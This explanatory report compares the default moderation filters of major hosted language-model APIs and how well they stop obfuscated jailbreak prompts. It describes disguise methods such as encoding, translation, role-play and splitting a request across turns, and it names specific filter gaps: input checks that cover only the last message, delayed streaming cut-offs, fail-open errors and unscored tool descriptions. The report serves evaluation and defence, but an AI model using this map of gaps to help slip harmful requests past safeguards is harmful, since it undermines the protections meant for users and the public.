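# Default moderation in hosted language-model APIs and how well it stops obfuscated harmful prompts

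## What is API moderation, and how does it differ from the model's own refusal?

API moderation is the automatic checking of what goes into and comes out of a language model offered through a hosted API (application programming interface). With a hosted API, the provider runs the model on its own machines, and customers' software sends it requests over the internet and receives answers. The provider can add a moderation layer, which consists of programs separate from the model that inspect requests or answers and flag or block them.

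Suppose someone using an application built on such a service asks for a program that steals passwords from other people's computers. This request can be stopped at three points. An input filter may check the prompt, usually before the model answers, and block it. If the prompt gets through, the model itself may decline because it was trained to turn down such requests, which is called a refusal. If the model writes the program, an output filter may check the answer before or during delivery and cut it off. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write this arrangement as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt. The inner filter either passes the prompt on or replaces it with a block, and the outer filter does the same to the answer.

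### Training and filtering

A model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other answer. During training, the developer uses examples and human feedback to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces, until it usually declines harmful requests. To change what the model refuses, the developer has to train it further or change the instructions that accompany the prompt.

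In *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, distinguishes filters, which it calls "guardrails", from "alignment", which is what training does to the model's own behaviour. Guardrails are programs separate from the model, and their operator can update them without changing it.

Some filters are simple rules, such as lists of banned words, but classifiers do most of the filtering. These are programs, often language models themselves, that sort text into categories like hate, violence or self-harm. They usually return a score or level rather than a yes or no. OpenAI's moderation model gives each category a confidence score between 0 and 1. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the company's classifiers grade text as safe, low, medium or high in severity. Someone then has to set a threshold, the score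 or level that counts as too high. A stricter threshold catches more harmful text, but also more harmless text.

Because the filter is separate, it can change while the model stays the same. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns customers who built their own rules on its scores that they may have to recalibrate them. Microsoft lets approved customers turn off some of its filters, which doesn't change the model's training. A filter can also fail while the model keeps working. If Microsoft's filtering system is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request complete without it and reports an error alongside the answer. The model's own refusal can't fail this way because it is part of producing the answer.

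In principle, the customer's software can also distinguish filtering from a refusal. Microsoft's service returns an error when a prompt triggers the input filter, and marks an answer that triggers the output filter with "content_filter". A model's refusal is normally a successful response whose text declines the request.

In the strict sense, a refusal comes from the model itself, while a stop by a classifier is a block. Anthropic's API blurs this distinction by returning the stop reason "refusal" when a classifier steps in. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists classifier stops under that label and the model's own refusals as standard text. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide that Anthropic published for one of its models, also distinguish the two but describe both as arriving under the "refusal" label. A further field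 names the policy area behind a classifier's stop, but Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* notes that it can be empty. A tester who simply counts "refusal" labels could therefore mistake the classifier's blocks for the model's own refusals.

A provider can use both moderation and refusal so that one may catch what the other misses. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers adopting "defence-in-depth", in which safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring limit the damage when any one of them fails. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same prompts. If a filter misses one harmful prompt in ten and the model answers one in ten, the two together let through one in a hundred, provided the failures are unrelated. If the same prompts get past both, one in ten still gets through. The US standards agency, NIST (2025),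 cautions that detection systems can themselves be attacked and that their failures may correlate with those of the models they monitor. Multiplying the two miss rates therefore probably underestimates how many harmful prompts get through.

### Jailbreaks and obfuscated prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. NIST defines it a little more broadly, as an attack by the system's own user to get around restrictions on the model's output. Providers also define the term differently, so two services that report "jailbreak detected" may have detected different things. In Google's *Safety settings*, the "jailbreak" category covers prompts designed to bypass safety filters. Microsoft's nearest category, "user prompt attacks", covers attempts to provoke behaviour that the model's training discourages, or to break the standing instructions that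 an application's developer has set.

An obfuscated prompt is a harmful request whose wording or form someone has changed so that its meaning is harder to detect. Many jailbreaks are obfuscated, but the two terms don't coincide. A blunt demand that the model ignore its rules is a jailbreak attempt that hides nothing, and a well-disguised request may slip past a filter only to meet a refusal. The broad kinds of disguise are these:

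- The sender alters characters, so that sensitive words no longer have their usual spelling.
- The sender encodes the request, turning it into a cipher or a machine format that the model can convert back.
- The sender translates the request into another language, typically one that safety training covers thinly.
- The sender frames the request as fiction or role-play, so that it appears to belong to a story or to a character without the usual limits.
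- The sender splits the request into parts, within one prompt or across several turns of a conversation, so that no single part looks harmful.

According to NIST, altered characters, encodings and less common languages work on models because they can take a prompt outside the range of the safety training while leaving it understandable to the model. NIST also says that role-play sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe. The difference matters for filters too, because an encoding hides the words themselves, while a fictional frame can leave every word readable and disguise only the purpose.

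A filter can look for signs of disguise in a prompt as well as for harmful subjects. Microsoft's Prompt Shields classifier, for example, covers attempts to change the system's rules, mock conversations planted inside a prompt, role-play and encoding. Such a classifier could in principle flag a disguised prompt without working out what the prompt asks for.

### What a bypass test measures

A report that a prompt "got past" an API's safeguards can mean that the filter didn't flag the prompt, that the model complied, or that a harmful answer reached the user. For the same prompt, some of these can be true and others false, so a study's headline number depends on which one it measured.

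An invented example shows how much the numbers can differ. A tester sends 100 harmful prompts to a service with its input and output filters set to block. The input filter blocks 60. Of the remaining 40, the model refuses 25 and gives harmful answers to 15. The output filter lets the refusals through and blocks 5 of the harmful answers, so 10 harmful answers reach the user. The tester then sends the same 100 prompts to the model with no filters and gets 30 harmful answers. The tester also sends 500 harmless prompts through the input filter, which flags 10 of them.

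| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate | Share of harmful items that a filter flags | 60% for the input filter; 5 of 15 harmful answers (33%) for the output filter |
| Pass rate | Share of harmful prompts flagged neither at input nor at output, whatever the model answered | 35% |
| Attack success rate | Share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer from the model, leaving filters out of account | 30% |
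| End-to-end success | Share of harmful prompts for which a harmful answer reaches the user after every filter has had its chance | 10% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless items that a filter flags | 2% |

A critic of this service could accurately report that 35% of harmful prompts evade its filters, and its provider could accurately report that 10% succeed.

The pass rate is the easiest of these to misread, because it includes prompts that the model refused. Xin and colleagues tested prompts that wrap a request in nested fiction on GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. For 27% of the prompts, OpenAI's moderation service flagged neither the input nor the output. But only 6% of all the prompts drew a harmful answer from the model, even ignoring the filters. Counting the 27% as successful attacks would overstate the success rate more than fourfold.

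Refusals also distort the figures for output filters. When Unit 42 ran 123 jailbreak prompts through three cloud platforms with only the output filters on, those filters blocked between zero and two answers per platform. The count was low partly because in many cases the model had already refused, leaving nothing to block, but the filters also missed some harmful answers. Refusals can also inflate the count. OpenAI notes that a refusal can itself trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject, which adds a detection even though the filter stopped nothing harmful. Studies also divide by different totals. Xin and colleagues count output detections as a share of all harmful prompts, not of harmful answers, which tends to make an output filter look weak when the model refuses a lot.

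End-to-end success is the most relevant of these measures for deciding whether a service is safe to offer, but it is harder to obtain. Xin and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if it passes both filters and the resulting answer serves the original harmful goal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which tests monitors for Google's Gemini models, similarly counts an attack as successful only if the monitor does not flag it and an automatic rater judges the model's response harmful. Checking the response matters because rewriting a request to disguise it can make it harmless, and a filter should let harmless requests through.

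The judge that decides what counts as harmful may be a person, another language model or a crude search for set phrases. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are unsound because the judges are unreliable or the studies measure different things under the same name. For example, one study may allow a single attempt per prompt while another counts the best of many. The system's configuration also matters, including the developer's instructions, the degree of randomness in the model's wording and, on a hosted API, the moderation settings.

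A high detection rate doesn't mean much without the false positive rate. Xin and colleagues paired 417 harmful prompts with 417 harmless ones on matching topics and ran both sets, without any jailbreak disguise, through several classifiers. Prompt-Guard, an openly available classifier from Meta, flagged every harmful prompt but also every harmless one.

### What "default" can mean

Researchers often describe the target of their tests as an API "with default settings", a phrase that covers quite different arrangements. A filter may block prompts and answers, or it may only annotate them, meaning that it reports a flag to the caller and blocks nothing. Microsoft assigns a standard set of filters to each model it sells on its cloud platform, and by default it rejects prompts and answers that exceed the severity threshold. OpenAI's moderation scores only annotate. OpenAI attaches them to an answer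 only if the customer requests them, the model generates its answer as usual, and the customer's software decides what to do next.

A provider may also leave its content filters off by default. Google does this with the adjustable filters in its Gemini API for Gemini 2.5 and later models, citing "the model's inherent safety". It still always blocks certain core harms, such as content that endangers children. Bricken and colleagues describe automated safety checks that run on every request to Claude Fable 5. An always-on classifier is a check of this kind that ordinary customers cannot switch off. It usually covers a narrower range of subjects than a general content filter. Under default settings, a disguised request for harassing messages may therefore meet a blocking filter at one provider and little besides the model's own training at another.

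## What happens to a request between the caller and the model?

Xin and colleagues represent the process as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))). The service checks the prompt, the model generates a response, and the service checks that response before delivering whatever remains. If the input check blocks the prompt, a real service normally stops without running the model.

The formula describes a service that blocks. A service that only annotates returns LLM(P), the model's answer to the unmodified prompt, with separate moderation verdicts on P and LLM(P).

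The input filter checks the prompt, and the output filter checks the model's answer. The input filter may not detect the meaning of an encoded request, but if the model decodes it and answers in plain language, the output filter has readable text to check. Xin and colleagues tested prompts that wrapped encrypted requests in programming tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 5% of the prompts and 24% of the answers. The output filter loses this advantage if the answer is also encoded. Microsoft lists a request for encoded output among the signs of an attack.

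### Microsoft's filter in the request path

Microsoft Foundry, a cloud platform for running models and agents, places filters between the caller and the model. Microsoft calls a set of these filters a guardrail. Each guardrail is a list of controls, and each control specifies a risk to look for, where to look for it, and whether to only annotate the content or also block it.

A customer attaches a guardrail to a deployment, which is the customer's own configured instance of a model, and calls to that deployment go through the guardrail. Microsoft also lets the caller override that guardrail for a single call by naming a different custom guardrail in a request header. Two requests to the same deployment can therefore go through different filters, so a tester needs to record the header as well as the deployment's settings.

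The input check covers less text than the model receives. The model receives every message in a chat request, typically the developer's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and the user's new message. According to Microsoft's setup guide, the check for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm covers the latest user message, as does the optional Prompt Shields check for jailbreaks. If someone splits a request over several turns, the input check may cover only the last piece. Xin and colleagues similarly say that jailbreaks that escalate gradually evade input filters that check individual prompts rather than the whole conversation. The output filter may still catch a harmful answer.

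Developers often paste outside material such as emails or web pages into a prompt. Foundry can check this material for "indirect attacks", which are instructions a third party has hidden in it to hijack the model. The check works on a document only if the developer marks where the document begins and ends.

A control that only annotates can mislead a tester. An example response in the Prompt Shields documentation contains "detected: true" and "filtered: false", meaning that the classifier recognised a jailbreak attempt but the service let it through because the customer had configured it not to act on the result. A tester who checks only whether an answer came back would wrongly record this as a miss by the classifier.

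The four harm categories work slightly differently because they have severity levels. Microsoft sets the default threshold at medium, so a prompt that the classifier rates as low-severity violence reaches the model. Its annotation can show the "low" rating along with "filtered: false".

Customers can choose between annotating and blocking for Prompt Shields, but they have less freedom with the four harm categories. An older Microsoft page, *Content filtering*, lists annotate-only as an option that requires Microsoft's approval. According to the current setup guide, ordinary customers can override the controls for these categories with other settings but can't delete them.

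### OpenAI's scores for the developer to act on

OpenAI offers its moderation model in two ways. Developers can send text to a standalone moderation endpoint, which returns only scores. Since June 4, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), they can also add a moderation setting to an ordinary generation request, and the response then includes scores for the input and the output alongside the answer. This inline moderation works in the Responses API and the Chat Completions API, two of OpenAI's interfaces for generating text.

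The moderation scores are only annotations, so the model answers as usual. Each result from OpenAI contains an overall flag and a yes or no for each category, along with the confidence scores.

Suppose a user asks an application how to shoplift, which is OpenAI's own example for its "illicit" category. The model either refuses or answers, and the response comes back with the input flagged and perhaps the output too. If the model answers, the user sees the answer unless the developer has written a rule to block it, such as showing an apology whenever the output is flagged. A published figure for how much "OpenAI's moderation" stops therefore depends partly on the blocking rule the researchers chose.

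The model has already processed the prompt by the time the developer sees the input score. Developers objected to this in *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One complained that inline scores keep unwanted answers from users but don't protect the developer's account, and feared that OpenAI might ban it over what users send. A reply recommended calling the standalone endpoint first to screen prompts.

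Following that recommendation means rebuilding the inner filter in the developer's own code, which scores the prompt, stops if the score is too high, and otherwise calls the model. The endpoint is free, but using it adds a request and some delay. Another developer in the thread liked the inline version for chains of operations, where one answer becomes the next input, because getting the score with the answer saves a separate call.

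OpenAI's moderation model doesn't classify audio. It accepts images, but several categories, including hate, harassment and illicit instructions, cover only text. An image sent without text gets a score of 0 in those categories, which a developer could easily mistake for a clean result even though the model hasn't checked the image for those harms.

### What the caller gets back

The same flag produces quite different responses under the two designs.

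| What the check flags | Microsoft Foundry, set to block | Microsoft Foundry, set to annotate | OpenAI inline moderation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt | An error with HTTP status 400, and no answer | The model's answer, with an annotation on the prompt | The model's answer, with a flag in the input result |
| The answer | HTTP status 200, with the answer withheld or cut short and the finish reason "content_filter" | The full answer, with an annotation on it | The full answer, with a flag in the output result |

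A web service reports the outcome of a request with an HTTP status code. Microsoft's service returns 400, the code for a faulty request, when it blocks a prompt, but 200, the code for success, when it blocks an answer. Software that checks only for errors will therefore detect blocked prompts and miss blocked answers. The error text can also mislead. One Microsoft example begins "The response was filtered", although the prompt caused the block and the model never wrote a response. Other fields are more useful, and in an example error from the older *Content filtering* page they list each harm category, its severity and whether it led to the block.

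Microsoft normally withholds all of the text when the output filter blocks an answer that would have been delivered in one piece. In rare cases, the caller may get part of a longer answer. A caller can also request several answers to one prompt. Microsoft filters each one separately, so one may arrive complete while another is missing. A tester who requests several answers has to decide whether one harmful answer among them counts as a bypass.

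### Streaming

Many applications stream answers, showing the text while the model is still writing it. An output filter can only check what the model has written so far, so the provider has to decide whether to hold text back until the check finishes.

According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the service by default collects each chunk of a streamed answer in a buffer, runs the filters on it, and then either releases the chunk or blocks it and returns an error. The user therefore sees the text arrive in chunks rather than word by word. If the filter blocks a later chunk, the earlier ones are already on the screen, so the caller gets a truncated answer.

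Microsoft also offers an Asynchronous Filter option, in which the service sends text immediately while the filters run alongside it. When a filter finds a violation, the service stops the stream, but Microsoft guarantees the violation signal only within about 1,000 characters of the offending content. The application is responsible for removing text the user has already seen. Microsoft initially planned to offer the feature only to customers it had approved for modified filters. The current documentation lists all customers as eligible, provided they have permission to change the filter settings. Microsoft suggests the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools.

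A sample in the same documentation illustrates the delay. The user asks for the lyrics of a Beatles song, and the text starts to appear. An annotation then marks characters 65 to 1,056 as safe for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. A second annotation flags copyrighted text in the same stretch, and the stream stops after close to 1,000 characters. In another sample, the first annotation covers characters 44 to 198 and the next covers 44 to 571. The filter apparently rechecks earlier text together with the new text, which should help it with answers whose meaning only becomes clear after a few sentences.

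Amazon's model platform, Bedrock, offers a similar choice. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default synchronous mode buffers and scans response chunks before sending them. AWS says this adds delay but gives better accuracy.

OpenAI's inline scores come later than any of these, arriving only once the full output is available. A developer in the forum thread found them in the event that marks the response as complete. An application that streams straight to the user has therefore shown the entire answer before it can read any score, including the one for the prompt. Developers can hold the answer back until the scores arrive, but then the user gets no benefit from streaming.

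If a filter recognises a harmful passage that starts at character 1,200 of a 3,000-character answer, how much the user sees depends on how the API delivers the text. With Microsoft's default, the user sees only the chunks released before the blocked one. With the asynchronous filter, the user may see text up to roughly character 2,200. With OpenAI's inline scores and live streaming, the user sees all 3,000 characters. The classifier's detection rate could be identical in all three cases. A study that counts every "content_filter" ending as a successful block would overstate the protection from the asynchronous mode, because a thousand characters may be enough to contain the harmful part.

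Filtering delays responses even without streaming. Microsoft says each point at which a guardrail checks a request adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds, depending on text length and the number of controls.

### Agents and tools

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps and can call tools, such as a search engine or a database. Harmful text can then enter or leave in the middle of the task, where checks on the user's prompt and the final answer don't reach. Foundry has four intervention points for agents:

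- At user input, a blocking control stops the prompt before it reaches the model.
- At a tool call, the filter reads what the agent is about to send to the tool. If it finds a violation, the call doesn't go ahead and the agent stops until the user writes again.
- At a tool response, the filter reads what the tool sends back before the agent stores it. If it finds a hidden instruction, for example, the agent stops immediately.
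- At output, the filter reads the final answer to the user.

Ordinary model deployments have only the first and last of these. Agent guardrails are still in preview, meaning Microsoft hasn't finalised them. According to Microsoft's overview, controls on agents always block when they detect a risk, with no annotate-only option.

The tool checks also require a tool that supports them. Microsoft lists eight, including Azure AI Search, Bing Grounding and Browser Automation. Customers can still configure a check for any other tool an agent uses, but the check has no effect.

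An agent's guardrail fully overrides the guardrail of the model underneath it. In Microsoft's example, the model's violence threshold is set to high for input and output. The agent's guardrail sets the threshold to low for both and has no violence control for tool calls or tool responses. As a result, the low threshold applies to what the user sends and receives, and nothing scans the tool traffic for violence. The low setting is stricter because it flags everything from low severity upwards, although Microsoft's table labels it "least restrictive".

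An agent's guardrail therefore replaces the model's rather than adding to it. If a customer turned on Prompt Shields for the model but left it out of the agent's guardrail, the agent would run without it. An agent with no guardrail of its own inherits the model's. Since ordinary customers can't delete the four harm controls on input and output, an agent's guardrail can loosen those controls but shouldn't be able to remove them.

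The settings may not work as described. In a support thread that Varshney (2025) answered for Microsoft, a customer reported trying to trigger every category of a saved filter on an agent, through both the test page and the API, but said the filters never triggered and the agent kept answering normally. This is one customer's report about a feature in preview, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. But it's a good reason for testers to confirm that a filter works on the agent before they measure how often prompts get past it.

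Foundry's agent guardrails cover only agents built in its Agent Service. Microsoft now also advertises "agent controls" that check inputs, outputs and tool calls against a customer's policies, including for agents that run outside Foundry.

OpenAI's inline moderation scores the arguments that the model sends to a tool and the tool's output, when these appear in the conversation. It doesn't score tool names, tool descriptions or schemas, which specify what a tool accepts or what format an answer must have. Developers usually write these themselves, so a user has little opportunity to hide anything there. The gap matters more if an application loads tools from third parties, because their descriptions reach the model without being scored.

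Scores that arrive with the finished response are also less helpful for agents than for chat. An application can use them to withhold text, but not to undo an action that a tool has already carried out. If the developer's own code runs the tool, it can check the scores on the proposed call first and decline to run it. OpenAI separately monitors some agent work by GPT-6 Astra, one of its most capable models, for signs of misalignment, and can stop a conversation for review.

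### When a check fails

A moderation step can break down or time out. A system "fails open" if it then lets requests through unchecked, and "fails closed" if it blocks them.

If Microsoft's filter fails, the request still goes through unfiltered. The caller gets status 200, an answer and an ordinary finish reason, as if the filter had approved the text, and the only difference is an error object with the code "content_filter_error" in the filter results. Microsoft advises developers to check for this error, but the service doesn't require them to.

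With OpenAI's inline moderation, the developer decides how to handle a failed check. If the check on the input or the output can't finish, its field in the response can contain an error instead of scores. OpenAI's Python and JavaScript examples raise an error in that case and stop before they read any flags, so an application that copies them fails closed. Simpler code that tests only whether the flag is true may treat a failed check as a clean one.

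Failed checks can also distort a bypass test. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful prompts to a service that fails open. The filters time out on 20 prompts, which pass unchecked, and miss 80 of the other 980. A simple count gives a pass rate of 10%, which is the rate for the service as users met it that day, but the classifiers missed only 8.2% of the prompts they checked. To report both figures, the tester has to save the error fields along with the answers.

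## Which checks do the main providers run by default?

As of early December 2026, Microsoft is the only main provider whose general content filter blocks by default for new customers. Google supplies a similar filter but leaves it off. OpenAI and Amazon offer filtering to developers who ask for it, and Anthropic runs always-on classifiers that mostly target a few subjects, such as cyberattacks and biology. Microsoft is also the only one whose documented defaults include a general check for jailbreak attempts, the kind of check most directly aimed at disguised prompts.

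The table shows the checks each service runs on text by default. The model's own refusals are in addition to these checks. The Google rows apply to Gemini 2.5 and later models, and the Anthropic row to Claude 4 and later.

| Service | What runs by default | Threshold | Does it block? | Who can turn it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Foundry | Filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm on prompts and answers; a jailbreak check on prompts; checks for protected text and code in answers | Medium severity for the four harms | Yes | Any customer can change the threshold, but only approved customers can turn the four harm filters off |
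| Google's Gemini API | Protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children; five adjustable filters are off | Fixed by Google | Yes, for core harms | Nobody, for core harms; any developer can turn the adjustable filters on |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information; four adjustable filters are off | Fixed by Google | Yes, for those two subjects | Nobody, for those two; developers can turn the adjustable filters on |
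| OpenAI's API | No general moderation scores | None | No | Nothing to turn off; the developer requests scores |
| Amazon Bedrock | Detection of apparent child sexual abuse images; later abuse checks for some models; no guardrail | Fixed by Amazon | Sometimes, for the images | The customer decides whether to create a guardrail |
| Anthropic's API | Classifiers for cyber and biological harm, copying of Claude's capabilities or reasoning, and other policy violations | Fixed by Anthropic | Yes | Nobody by an ordinary setting; some approved customers get adjusted safeguards |

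### Microsoft blocks at medium severity

Microsoft assigns each model a guardrail called Microsoft.DefaultV2 unless the customer chooses another. For text models, Microsoft lists seven checks in the default configuration. Four screen both prompts and answers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, with the threshold at medium. Another screens prompts for jailbreak attempts. The remaining two screen answers for protected material, meaning text or code that may belong to someone else. The check for indirect attacks, which hide instructions in documents, isn't on the list, so a customer who wants it has to add it.

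Under Microsoft's severity definitions, text that seeks instructions for hurting a person or an animal counts as medium violence, so the default filter should block it. Prejudiced opinions and stereotypes count as low-severity hate, and a request for instructions on drastic, unhealthy weight loss counts as low-severity self-harm. Both reach the model under the default settings. The filter may also block some harmless text, because Microsoft rates historical references to genocide as medium even when they don't endorse it, although it also lists history among the safe contexts.

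The definitions also affect how disguised prompts are rated. For all four harms, the low level includes some fictional content, such as a violent scene in a novel that doesn't glorify the violence. Putting a request in a story might therefore lower its rating even if the classifier interprets the text correctly. A story that contains usable instructions for violence should still be rated medium.

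Translating a harmful prompt may also help it get past the filters. Microsoft trained and tested the four harm filters on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in other languages. A prompt in Swahili is held to the same default threshold, but the classifier may judge it less accurately.

Some models get different checks. Microsoft exempts Whisper, a speech-to-text model, and adds checks to image generators, for example on depictions of public figures. According to its documentation for the older version of the Foundry portal, Microsoft filters text but not images for two of Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models. The same page gives a low threshold for image generation, while the current page gives medium, so it's worth checking which page a published description of the defaults relies on.

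Customers have to apply to Microsoft to turn off any of the four harm filters, using a form called "Limited Access Review: Modified Guardrails" or a separate form for the US government cloud. Any customer can loosen the filters without approval by moving the threshold from medium to high, which flags only the most severe content. Going by Microsoft's definitions, the high threshold would let through a request for instructions on injuring one person but still block the planning of a bomb attack. Microsoft says customers can keep receiving annotations at severity levels they no longer block, so they can still record what the stricter setting would have caught.

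### Google's default went from medium to off

Google used to block potentially unsafe text by default. In the PaLM API, which preceded the Gemini API, Google set the filters for sexual, violent, dangerous and medical content to "Block some", which blocked text with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. It set the filters for derogatory and toxic content to the stricter "Block most", which also blocked text with a low probability.

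By July 2024, the Gemini API had four adjustable filters, covering harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Google set all four to "Block some" by default, for both prompts and answers. Developers could loosen the setting in their API requests, as far as "Block none".

On September 24, 2024, Google released new versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash with the safety filters off unless a developer turned them on. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) explained in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* that this let developers choose settings to suit their applications. They also reported that the new models refused less often, so both the filters and the models became more permissive, although they said that Google continued to uphold its content safety policies. Simon Willison, a software developer who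 writes about language models, called the new filter default "a welcome change".

The announcement covered only the new models, and for a while the default depended on which model a developer called. In November 2025, Google listed "Block none" as the default for newer stable models and "Block some" for all others. In another paragraph on the same page, Google still wrote, without distinguishing between models, that the API blocked content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe, so anyone who read only that paragraph would have thought the filters were on.

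Google's current documentation lists "Off" as the default setting for the adjustable filters in Gemini 2.5 and later. Google has also added an adjustable filter for jailbreaks, which is off by default too. A developer can turn on any of these filters without approval by naming the category and a threshold in the request.

The "Off" and "Block none" settings both let everything through, but "Block none" still returns safety ratings that a developer can use for custom moderation, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for users of its app-development platform Firebase. "Off", the current default, returns no ratings, so a developer doesn't find out what the filter would have flagged.

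Google's old medium threshold also differs from Microsoft's, because Microsoft grades how severe the content is, while the Gemini API grades how likely it is to be unsafe. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", even though a reader might find the second more severe. A Gemini filter set to medium could therefore block a mild insult with a high probability score and pass a more dangerous text with a low one.

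#### The cloud version

Google also sells access to Gemini through Google Cloud, on a service formerly called Vertex AI. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the adjustable filters there are off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards. The page lists four filters, none of them for jailbreaks, so a developer who switches from the Gemini API to the cloud version may lose that option. If a developer sets a threshold through the cloud API, the filter by default blocks when either the probability or the severity of the harm reaches that threshold.

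Developers on the cloud version can turn the filters off freely, but Google doesn't offer all users of stable model versions the "Block none" setting, which provides scores without blocking anything.

On the cloud page, the main list of settings and the description of the web console give "Off" as the default, but the instructions for one way of calling the API still give "block medium and above", which looks like a leftover from the old default. Because "Off" returns no safety ratings, a response that includes them suggests that a filter is running.

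#### What Google always blocks

It is harder to tell how much protection remains when the adjustable filters are off. The Gemini API page gives only one example of the core harms that Google always blocks, content that endangers children. The Firebase guide adds cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and Google says these protections apply to all prompts and responses. But the same guide's list of filters that developers can't adjust includes only prohibited content, such as child sexual abuse material, and sensitive personal information, such as national ID numbers. Google lists the same two for the cloud version.

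Separate classifiers may handle those two subjects, while the protection against cyberattacks and weapons may come at least partly from the model's training. Google doesn't make this clear in its descriptions. The difference matters for disguised prompts because protection that comes from training depends on the model refusing, so a jailbreak that defeats the model's refusals could defeat it too.

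### OpenAI and Amazon leave general filtering to the developer

OpenAI's API returns general moderation scores only when the developer requests them. The scores cover 13 categories, including harassment, instructions for illegal acts and several kinds of self-harm content. No category covers jailbreak attempts, so the scores check for harmful subjects but not for attempts to disguise them.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the free moderation endpoint, though it says developers may prefer to build their own filter. It also recommends attaching to each request a safety identifier, a scrambled code that stands for one end user. This helps OpenAI trace abuse to an individual and makes one person's misuse less likely to disrupt access for the developer's whole organisation. So OpenAI monitors for abuse and can act against accounts even when the developer requests no moderation scores,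 in addition to monitoring GPT-6 Astra's agent work.

Amazon Bedrock's general filters are part of Bedrock Guardrails and don't apply until the customer sets them up. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the customer creates a guardrail, chooses its filters, saves a version and then gives the guardrail's ID and version when calling a model. These go in the request's header or body, depending on the type of call. If a request doesn't name a guardrail, normally none applies, even if the account has one. However, AWS also allows guardrails to be enforced across accounts, so a developer who joins a large company may find that an administrator has already imposed one.

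Customers choose which protections a Bedrock guardrail includes, whereas Microsoft's default has a particular set. The available content filters cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, and the customer sets the strength of each. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a guardrail can consist of a single policy, so a company could create one that blocks only its competitors' names and lets harmful prompts through.

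AWS also charges for guardrails, by each type of policy that the customer configures, even when the guardrail finds nothing wrong. If it blocks a prompt, the customer pays for the check but not for the model. The cheapest configuration is therefore the one with no filter, though the model's maker or AWS may have good reasons for leaving the choice to customers.

Bedrock isn't entirely without checks when there is no guardrail. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, describes automated detection of apparent child sexual abuse material in image inputs and outputs. If AWS finds any, it "may block the request" and return an error. For text, the page describes checks that happen after the fact:

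- For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps traffic that a classifier has flagged for up to 30 days and runs automated abuse detection on it offline.
- For Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days for the same purpose, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. Customers in one programme for large organisations are exempt from this retention until December 31, 2026.

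These offline checks can lead AWS to question a customer or suspend access, but they don't stop the answer from reaching the user. They therefore wouldn't affect a measurement of how many disguised prompts get through, unless AWS suspended the tester's account.

On Amazon Bedrock, the default protection against most harmful text is the model's training. AWS markets Guardrails as adding safeguards "beyond what's natively available". It also says on its security blog that Bedrock's models come with their own safety mechanisms, and it presents input checks as something customers can add.

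### Anthropic's classifiers are always on

Anthropic has no equivalent of Microsoft's severity setting. Since Claude 4, its API has run classifiers that can cut off a streamed answer, and Anthropic marks the feature as "Always on". For its newer models, Anthropic lists the areas in which a classifier can decline a request:

- cyber harm, such as malware or the development of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws
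- biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods
- help with developing competing AI models
- attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning
- "general harms", meaning anything else that falls under Anthropic's usage policy

Only the first two and part of the last concern public harm in the usual sense. The other two mainly protect Anthropic's commercial interests, so a count of blocked requests can include prompts that a content filter elsewhere would have no reason to block.

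It is unclear how much the "general harms" category covers. Anthropic's usage policy is so broad that a classifier covering all of it would resemble a general content filter. But when Anthropic explains to Fable users why a request might fail, it focuses on the four named areas. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the cyber and biology safeguards as intentionally broad and the restrictions on AI development as narrow, and doesn't mention hate speech or harassment. Developers can't assume that the always-on classifiers will keep bullying or sexual content out of an application.

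Anthropic offers more general filtering, but not by default. Its *API Safeguards Tools* mentions free "additional safety filters" that detect potentially harmful prompts in real time. Customers have to contact the company to get them. Anthropic also suggests that customers consider a moderation API or a second Claude model as a moderator, with people reviewing what it flags. In *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API*, the company calls safety "a shared responsibility" and warns that its own features "are not failsafe".

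Customers also have to contact Anthropic to loosen its classifiers. Its *Usage Policy* describes programmes through which they can apply for adjusted safeguards, including one for cybersecurity work and one for the life sciences. Microsoft has a similar approval process, but it also lets ordinary customers change the threshold.

Anthropic's apps and API can handle a blocked request differently. By default, the apps pass many requests blocked by a Fable classifier to a less capable model, which may answer them. On the API, this fallback is off until the developer configures it, so the caller receives only the "refusal" label.

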